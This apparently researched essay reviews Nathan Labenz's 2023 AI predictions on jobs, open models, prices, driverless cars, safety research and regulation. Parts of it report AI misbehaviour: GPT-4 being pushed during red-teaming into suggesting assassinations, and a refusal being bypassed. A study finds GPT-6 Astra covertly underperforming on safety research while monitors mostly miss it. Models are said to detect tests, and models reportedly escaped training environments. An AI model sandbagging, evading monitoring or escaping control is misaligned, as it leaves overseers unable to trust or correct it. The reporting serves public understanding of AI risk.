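Whether this works depends on how much more software people want:

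change in jobs = growth in demand for software ÷ growth in output per programmer

If each programmer produces ten times as much software, employment rises only if customers want more than ten times as much. Labenz found such growth in demand plausible in the near term but doubted it would last. He said that many bank branch employees now sell mortgages, and that an AI may one day do that too.

The evidence since then is mixed. Chen and Stratton found that gains in coding productivity did not fully carry through to employment. In the study that MIT Sloan describes, downloads did not rise to match the extra software, which counts against the bank-teller argument. But download figures leave out the software that companies write for their own use, which may account for most of the unmet demand.

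Young workers seem to have done worse. In 2025, the Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found from payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% since late 2022, relative to less exposed work, while older workers in the same occupations kept their jobs. Technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic, so AI may not explain the whole fall.

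Speeding up many of a job's tasks is still far from doing the whole job. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tested six models on 11 tasks from its own work, including designing graphics and drafting short articles. Mantell and Stewart (2026) wrote in *The Epoch Brief* that AI could "not yet" automate Epoch.

### Moats and open models

In 2023 investors were arguing about which AI companies would make money. Labenz thought the leaders had moats. He listed nine for OpenAI and thought Google had mostly the same ones. For example, OpenAI had feedback from an enormous number of users and privileged access to Microsoft's computing power. Its models were also good enough to help prepare training data for their successors. He considered network effects the weakest moat, because customers could easily switch to another company's model.

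He also agreed with Emad Mostaque, then head of Stability AI, that open models would always lag behind closed ones. GPT-4 scored 86% on MMLU, while MPT-7B-Chat, the best model on his leaderboard with a fully open licence, scored 32%. Each question has four possible answers, so guessing would score 25%.

That comparison went out of date within days of the recording. On 18 July, Meta released Llama 2 with a licence that let most companies use it commercially. Its largest version scored about 69% on MMLU. It was still well behind the leaders. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers chips and AI, gives it 39.9 on a combined score from four tests, against 75.7 for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. But by December 2024, an open model from DeepSeek had roughly caught up with GPT-4o.

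Open models still lag, usually by several months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score as each of the best open models. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177. Kimi's gap was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights in November, and it grows by a day each day until a better open model appears.

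Epoch AI put the average gap between open and closed models since January 2026 at four months. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a wider gap in cybersecurity by comparing the top open model with earlier closed ones. *How far behind are open models?* gives a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, deliberately or not, so the private figure is probably closer to what users would notice. All of these comparisons leave out models that AI companies have not released.

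Whether a few months' lead counts as a moat depends on the customer. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, argues that many people keep paying for the best closed models because those models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible. But once an open model can do a task, the cost of that task falls enormously. The leaders' advantage is therefore strongest in the hardest work, and they have to keep renewing it.

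Computing power has proved to be a moat. When Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 in July 2026, demand was so high that the company stopped taking new subscribers after three days, according to Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*. Releasing the weights lets other companies run the model on their own machines, which partly makes up for Moonshot's shortage of computing power.

### Prices

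Labenz said OpenAI had cut its prices by 98% in a year, from 6 cents per thousand tokens to 0.15 cents, or from $60 per million tokens to $1.50 in the units companies use now. He saw no sign that prices would stop falling. In the late 2024 Future of Life Institute interview, he compared the original GPT-3 with the much better GPT-4o mini and put the total fall at about a thousandfold. OpenAI's list prices show a smaller fall, 400-fold for input text and 100-fold for output.

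The price of the best models has fallen much less. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gave Kimi's price as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the same as OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol and half the price of Claude Opus 5.5. That puts Opus at $4 and $20, compared with $30 and $60 for GPT-4 in 2023. Reasoning models also use many more tokens per answer, which cancels some of the saving. A company that always wants the strongest model may have a larger bill than before, even though work that GPT-3 could do now costs almost nothing.

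Labenz expected the leading AI companies' low prices to keep challengers out, since nobody could undercut them by much. Moonshot still entered the market with a model that cost the same as GPT-6.1 Sol and scored close to the best.

### The live players

Part 3 also lists "live players", the organisations Labenz thought could shape how AI develops. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic came first, and they still make the strongest public models. He also named Meta, Microsoft, Tesla, Salesforce, Replit and xAI.

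The independent start-ups on the list did badly:

- Stability AI had made its name with the image generator Stable Diffusion. Mostaque resigned in March 2024, when the company was short of money.
- Inflection had just raised $1.3 billion, and Labenz said he should add it to his slide. Microsoft hired its founders and most of its staff in March 2024.
- Character makes chatbots that act as companions. Google hired back its founders in August 2024 and licensed its technology, only months after Labenz had called the company a dark horse in the 2024 edition from The Cognitive Revolution.

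These outcomes fit another of his 2023 expectations, that the market would probably end up as an oligopoly of mostly the same big technology companies as before.

His biggest omission was China's AI companies. He listed the Chinese Communist Party instead, and thought it was more interested in surveillance and drones than in general language models. DeepSeek was founded only that July, but Moonshot already existed and Alibaba had released a language model in April. In the 2024 edition Labenz said China was "not too far behind" the United States, though he thought the American ban on chip exports might hold it back. Later that year he still expected the future of open models to depend mainly on Meta, with the French company Mistral a distant second.

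By October 2026 Chinese companies were largely competing with one another for the lead in open models. Franzen (2026) reported in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* that Kimi had overtaken models from Xiaomi and DeepSeek, and even OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, on one widely used index. The top open model in Barry's cybersecurity comparison came from another Chinese company, Z.ai. Amazon, which now makes the best American open model, was not on the 2023 list either.

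### Driverless cars

Labenz thought the gap between public opinion and reality was widest for driverless cars. He mostly heard that they were a decade away or would never work. He had recently borrowed a neighbour's Tesla with Full Self-Driving software and taken his grandmother home from Detroit to Ohio, four hours each way. The car stopped in a few places where it shouldn't have, but it never seemed confused or likely to hit anything. He concluded that it was plausibly safer than a human driver, as Tesla claimed, and close to ready for general use.

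Eight hours is far too short to show this, because crashes are rare. American police record about 6 million a year over some 3 trillion miles of driving, or roughly one per 500,000 miles. If crashes happen at random, the chance of a trip without one is

P(no crash) = e^(−miles driven ÷ average miles between crashes)

At the human crash rate, a driver has a 99.9% chance of completing a 500-mile trip without a crash. A system that crashes ten times as often would still have a 99% chance. Showing with 95% confidence that a system is at least as safe as human drivers would take about 1.5 million miles without a crash. Labenz was also supervising the car, so even a much longer trip would have tested the software and the driver together.

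Labenz partly acknowledged a different problem with Tesla's statistics. As he understood them, Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag went off, while the figures for other cars came from police reports. Many minor crashes lead to a police report but don't set off an airbag, so Tesla would look safer even if its cars crashed just as often. Drivers also tend to take over in difficult situations, so the software drives the easier miles.

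He also recommended trying Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company in San Francisco. That October, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over. California suspended the company's permits, and General Motors stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024.

Waymo, Google's sister company, did much better. When Labenz rode in one of its cars in San Francisco in 2024, he was checking his phone within five minutes. He told the Future of Life Institute that Waymo was the real proof that driverless cars can work, and that it was fair to be more sceptical about Tesla.

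The statistics for Waymo are also much stronger. In December 2024, Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re published a study of 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had nine claims for property damage and two for injuries, while human drivers would have been expected to cause 78 and 26 over the same distance. Insurance claims are a fairer measure than airbag deployments because the study counted them the same way for Waymo and human drivers. But Waymo helped write the study, and 25 million miles is too few to compare deaths, since Americans drive nearly 80 million miles for each person killed.

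Tesla took longer than Labenz expected. It opened a robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, two years after his trip, with an employee in the front passenger seat to watch the road. In January 2026 it began offering some rides without an employee in the car. Labenz was right that driverless cars were much closer than most people thought, but he based that judgment mainly on Tesla, which was not the first company to offer driverless rides.

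## What did it fear, what did it recommend, and what happened?

Labenz ended Part 3 by asking what would happen if AI surpassed the best human minds. He thought it "not credible" that this would always turn out fine. He argued that people dominate the Earth because of their intelligence, which has gone badly for many other species, and that smarter AI could go badly for people in the same way. In the 2026 law-school edition, he added that prehistoric hunters drove many large animals to extinction without planning to.

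This history shows that a more intelligent species can do enormous harm without meaning to, but it is much weaker evidence of how likely AI is to do so. Mammoths could not influence what humans were like, whereas developers train their models and can test them before release. The argument therefore depends on how well developers can control what they build, and Labenz had seen some evidence of this firsthand.

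### What he found on the red team

In Part 3 Labenz mentioned only briefly that GPT-4 had once suggested targeted assassinations to him. He gave a fuller account that November in an interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast. He had played an anti-AI radical who wanted to slow the field down, and over several rounds he pushed the model to be more extreme, until it suggested killing people. When he asked for names, it listed them and gave reasons for each. In 2026 Labenz told the law students that this was "the AI's idea", which is true but leaves out that he had pushed the model to be more extreme.

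OpenAI had trained that early version purely to be helpful, rewarding answers that satisfied the user, whatever the request. Labenz concluded that a developer can make a model powerful without doing any work to make it safe. OpenAI later gave the testers a "Safety" edition, which refused a blunt question about how to kill as many people as possible. Within minutes, Labenz got round the refusal with a trick he thought too simple to call a jailbreak. OpenAI's staff told him they couldn't reproduce the problem.

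Labenz asked whether OpenAI had a plan for controlling its next model, and staff said there was one but that they couldn't describe it. He then went to a member of OpenAI's board, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it. Soon afterwards OpenAI removed him from the red team for talking to outsiders.

Labenz later concluded that he had seen the company at an unusually early moment. The first version of ChatGPT resisted his old prompts far better. But one of them kept working on GPT-4. In it, he told the model to play a criminal and trick someone into revealing their mother's maiden name, and he used the term "spear phishing" (a scam aimed at a particular person). The June 2023 edition of GPT-4 still complied, after Labenz had reported the prompt several times. The November edition refused his original wording but accepted a milder version.

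The scam prompt is better evidence than the assassination story, because Labenz ran the same words on each new version and OpenAI knew about them. It supports his claim that the company had no easy way to switch off a particular behaviour, though a single prompt can't show how often GPT-4 misbehaved, and OpenAI may have had more urgent things to fix. Labenz still thought GPT-4 did far more good than harm, because good medical advice for the whole world mattered more to him than an increase in scams. He feared models trained at 10, 100 or 1,000 times the scale.

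### The survey and the extinction statement

Labenz cited a 2022 survey by the research project AI Impacts to show that experts were worried too. In it, 48% of respondents saw at least a 10% chance that the long-run effect of advanced AI would be "extremely bad", with human extinction as the example. Critics said that researchers who weren't worried had ignored the survey. Labenz accepted that this was possible but still found the result striking.

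AI Impacts had contacted about 4,300 people who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and about 17% responded. If everyone who ignored the survey would have given a lower risk, the worried share of the whole group was

0.17 × 0.48 ≈ 0.08

or 8%. If the people who ignored it thought like those who answered, the share was 48%. Labenz's reply doesn't narrow that range. The median respondent put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%, and a quarter put it at zero.

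*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), a larger survey with 2,778 respondents, found similar results. Between 38% and 51% of the researchers, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. The response rate was again low, at about 15%, so this survey doesn't resolve the complaint about selective response either.

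Labenz also said he didn't much care whether the risk was 5%, 10% or 50%, since any of these would justify trying to reduce it. This reasoning supports safety research, which costs little compared with what is at stake, but it supports slowing AI down less strongly. Delay has downsides too, and weighing them against the risk requires some idea of how big the risk is.

In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published the extinction statement, a single sentence calling for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed it, as did Bill Gates and two winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Some critics dismissed it as hype for the companies' products. Labenz replied that business was booming and that the companies needed more chips rather than more attention.

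He could have made a stronger reply by pointing to the two prizewinners, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Hinton had just left Google, Bengio was a university professor, and neither was selling a chatbot. A more serious suspicion was that the leading companies wanted strict rules to keep out smaller rivals. Labenz had listed safety work among OpenAI's competitive advantages, and he noted that companies with the best models would find it easiest to meet rules on training data, because they could use those models to check the data. Companies can benefit from rules and still sincerely believe in the danger, so the signatures alone don't show their motives.

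### The companies' plans

OpenAI had a plan in three steps for alignment, which means getting an AI system to do what its developers and users intend. The first step was to train models with human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model learns to give each answer a score that predicts their choices:

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A scores one point more than B, the formula predicts that people will prefer A about 73% of the time. OpenAI then trains the main model to produce high-scoring answers. This stops working when people can't tell which answer is better, so the second step was to train AI to help them judge. The third step was to train AI to do alignment research.

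Labenz's reaction to the plan as a whole was "yikes", though he admitted he had nothing better to offer. He said the first step was largely done and the second was under way, but he called the third "mythical". OpenAI had recently used GPT-4 to explain what individual neurons do in GPT-2, a much smaller and older model. Only about 1,000 of some 300,000 neurons got an explanation that scored well, so Labenz had good reason to think the third step was far off.

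In July 2023, shortly before Labenz recorded Part 3, OpenAI announced a "Superalignment" team led by Ilya Sutskever, its chief scientist, and Jan Leike. The team aimed to build a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher and to solve the alignment of superintelligent AI within four years. Leike told 80,000 Hours that he expected AI to help with research into models' internal workings, with studying how training on some tasks carries over to others, and with supervising work too difficult for people to check alone.

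Labenz took the deadline as a sign that OpenAI thought AGI was fairly close. OpenAI also promised the team 20% of its computing power, which he praised that November as a tangible commitment, probably worth tens of millions of dollars or more. The promise was smaller than it sounded, because it covered 20% of "the compute we've secured to date", spread over four years, and OpenAI kept buying more chips.

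Even so, OpenAI didn't keep the pledge, according to *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power to combat the most dangerous* (Kahn, 2024), which relied on unnamed people familiar with the team. Quartz, which drew on the same reporting, said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team ten months after announcing it. According to Tech Brew, the *New Yorker* later reported that the team got only 1% to 2% of the company's computing power, on its oldest hardware. That percentage may be of a larger total than the pledge's 20%, but the repeated refusals also suggest that OpenAI didn't keep the pledge.

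Anthropic mainly relied on a written constitution, or list of principles. Its model criticises and rewrites its own answers using these principles, then learns from the improved versions. Later the model also compares pairs of answers, a job human raters do at OpenAI. Labenz thought this worked quite nicely. But a model may overlook the same faults when it judges an answer as when it writes one.

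Anthropic also said it didn't know how hard alignment would be. In Labenz's summary, it could be as hard as ordinary engineering, a Moon landing or a centuries-old problem in theory, or it could be impossible. He found this alarming. Anthropic was at least candid, and its uncertainty gave it good reason to prepare for several possibilities.

### Can AI do alignment research?

By 2026 AI could do some of the work in OpenAI's third step. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues, August 2026) describes how AI agents at Anthropic worked on ten known faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. In 2023 Labenz did not think AI was close to this.

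The researchers could measure every one of those faults, so the agents could try an idea and see whether it worked. Choosing what to study is harder. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) gave models 92 pairs of safety research proposals and asked which proposal in each pair was better. The best model agreed with experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would get about 46 pairs right, give or take five, and the model got about 55, so luck could almost explain its result. When Sarah Wang repeated the test in November with newer models, two scored near chance and one below it.

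A model may also not do its best. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI gave GPT-6 Astra matched programming tasks, described either as safety research or as work to make AI more capable. The model completed about 16% of the graded items in the capabilities version but about 10% in the safety version, and it didn't say it was holding back. OpenAI's monitoring mostly missed this. The drop was linked to the model's ethical doubts about the tasks, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of them.

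The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed almost no gap, so more capable models don't necessarily behave this way. But the result raises a concern about a plan that hands safety research to AI, because people would rely on the AI most for work they were least able to check.

### "Servants", not yet "scientists"

In 2023, Labenz wanted people to adopt existing AI as fast as they could and accept the economic disruption. He also wanted developers to be extremely careful about making models larger and more powerful, because he thought there was little room left between expert ability and superhuman intelligence. He summed up his position as yes to AI servants, but not yet to AI scientists.

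In The Cognitive Revolution's *The Case for Cautious AI Optimism, from the Consistently Candid podcast*, recorded in 2024, Labenz said he would probably end up endorsing a short pause, either then or after one more generation of models. He thought AI could become much more useful in the meantime without another tenfold increase in computing power. His example was a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained further for Harvey, a legal AI company. As he remembered it, users preferred its answers to the ordinary model's more than 90% of the time, and he guessed that the extra training had added only 10% to 20% to the computing bill.

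Supporters of faster progress objected that slowing AI down would cause deaths it could have prevented, as the investor Marc Andreessen argued in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023). Labenz's own experience later gave this argument some support. The models that kept up with his son's cancer doctors were several generations beyond GPT-4, and the pause he was leaning towards might have delayed them.

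Some accelerationists, as people on this side of the debate call themselves, went further and opposed even voluntary rules. When 35 venture capital firms backed safety commitments in late 2023, the reaction was hostile, and some people called for a boycott of the firms. Labenz told 80,000 Hours that the backlash was bad tactics, because an industry that wants to avoid clumsy regulation needs to show that it has its risks under control.

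People who wanted a complete halt thought Labenz was asking for too little. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk whom Labenz had read since 2007, argued in *Time* in 2023 for a worldwide shutdown of large training runs, enforced if necessary by air strikes on data centres. He reasoned that methods that control weaker AI may fail on AI much smarter than people, and that nobody would get a second try. On this view, proceeding carefully is pointless, because developers can learn little from success with today's models about how to control a much smarter one.

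Labenz answered in February 2026, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Success without Dignity?*. He took the concern seriously but said it assumed a single AI far more powerful than everything else. He saw several companies with models of similar strength, each needing enormous computing power, so that other systems might keep a bad one in check. This is a reason to doubt that one mistake would be fatal. It is less reassuring if the models share the same faults, or if they gradually leave people with no role, a danger Labenz also raised.

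### Towards AI scientists

The leading companies made AI scientists an explicit goal. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company expected to have an intern-level AI research assistant in 2026 and a true automated researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 OpenAI said it had met the first goal. The proofs and discoveries of the past year came from models much like the ones Labenz had wanted to hold back.

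Anthropic had promised to pause if it couldn't develop a certain level of capability safely, but it dropped that commitment early in 2026. Labenz told the law students that it did so because it thought its rivals would carry on anyway and be less careful. He called this "not a crazy position", since he trusted Anthropic more than its competitors. But each company can make the same argument about the others, and if they all do, none of them will pause.

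Some people who work on AI want limits on it. According to Office of Rep. Josh Gottheimer's *Gottheimer Supports "Pacing the Frontier" Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation* (2026), more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had signed the "Pacing the Frontier" letter by August. Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman, called for mandatory rules, citing recent incidents in which he said OpenAI and Anthropic models had escaped from secure training environments and hacked real organisations.

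### Limits on computing power

In 2023 Labenz was watching whether governments would require a licence for the largest training runs. People were proposing thresholds of 10^24 or 10^25 arithmetic operations. These thresholds were attractive because regulators can count operations before a model exists, while nobody can measure its abilities until afterwards. OpenAI favoured licences for models well beyond existing ones and no restrictions on small projects.

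The difficulty is that developers keep finding ways to get more from each operation:

effective compute = operations used × efficiency of the method

Ho and colleagues estimated in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025) that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 5 × 10^23 three years later (10^26 ÷ 6³), which is below both thresholds Labenz mentioned.

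Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, confirmed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this is a practical problem. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that were more capable than any model before them. Kaplan credited better algorithms with most of the recent growth in ability. Labenz's advice had a similar gap, because he worried most about scaling up pre-training, while much of the later progress came from reinforcement learning and from letting models reason longer before answering.

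Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse had raised a version of this problem with him in their 2024 conversation. Someone had just reproduced GPT-2 for $20, five years after its release, and she worried that a pause would only last until anyone could train a dangerous model at home. Labenz replied that a leading model also needs vast amounts of data and a very skilled team, and he guessed that open models would take a couple of years to catch up with the leaders. Hobbyists still can't train a leading model, but well-funded Chinese companies now release open models only months behind the leaders, so a pause that covered only American companies would provide much less time than he thought.

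### Regulation

Labenz described Europe as the strictest regulator in 2023, with China probably next. Japan was promising companies a free hand, and the United States had almost no rules because it hadn't done anything yet. The order has held up fairly well:

- The European Union passed its AI Act in 2024. Since August 2025 developers of the most powerful general-purpose models have had to assess and reduce serious risks, and the law presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 operations.
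- China issued its rules on generative AI in July 2023, at about the time Labenz was recording, and made them milder than the draft he described.
- Japan passed a law in 2025 that promotes AI and contains no penalties.
- The United States still has no federal law on frontier AI, though members of Congress have proposed several.

Labenz didn't foresee that American states would fill part of the gap. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, so by Kaplan's account many of the newest Claude models may fall outside the definition. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. It applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026).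 A company can't avoid this revenue test by training its models more efficiently. Illinois will require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026).

These state laws mostly make companies disclose what they are doing. None of them requires the kind of licence Labenz was watching for.

Labenz disliked the American ban on selling advanced chips to China because he thought it gave China more reason to blockade or attack Taiwan, where most of the best chips are made.

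### Layers of defence

By early 2026 Labenz was a little more hopeful, though he still put the chance of catastrophe anywhere between 10% and 90%. Models understood human values much better than he had expected, and he said he would trust Claude with his email sooner than a human assistant he had interviewed a couple of times. But whenever he asked researchers whether anyone was working on a safety method that would "really work", they basically said no. In the law-school edition from The Cognitive Revolution, he cited a survey in which very few alignment researchers expected a breakthrough that would solve the whole problem.

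He saw steady but incomplete progress instead. When a new kind of bad behaviour appears, developers usually reduce it by two thirds to 90% in the next generation of models. After three rounds, 0.1% to 4% of the behaviour would be left. Meanwhile, people give AI bigger jobs. Labenz imagined handing over three months of work at a time, with a one in 10,000 chance that the AI would actively sabotage it. A million such projects would produce about 100 cases of sabotage. He asked a couple of people at Anthropic about this picture, and they said it seemed about right.

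The measured improvements may also overstate the real ones. Models increasingly detect when someone is testing them, so good behaviour in a test is weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

Labenz therefore put his hopes in combining several imperfect defences. Developers can train models to behave better, use other models to screen requests and answers, and ban users who cause trouble. Outside the AI companies, he wanted software that mathematicians can prove secure and better preparation for pandemics. If three safeguards each miss 10% of dangerous actions and fail independently, only one in 1,000 gets past all three, but if they share a weakness, as many as one in ten could. Geoffrey Irving, the chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, told Labenz that such a shared failure was a serious possibility.

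Labenz also told the law students that he had signed "a recent call for a ban on superintelligence". This was probably a statement from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported that the statement sought a ban until there was broad scientific agreement that superintelligence could be built safely. The institute's announcement, by Hardin (2026), adds public support as a second condition for lifting the ban.

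Signing it went further than his 2023 advice to be careful, but he was uneasy about how a ban would work. He didn't know what would count as superintelligence, or how developers would know they were building it. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, by Sanders and Casar, describes a bill with the same problem. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes any AI that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, and Labenz had said in 2023 that GPT-4 could already do better than the average person on most tasks.
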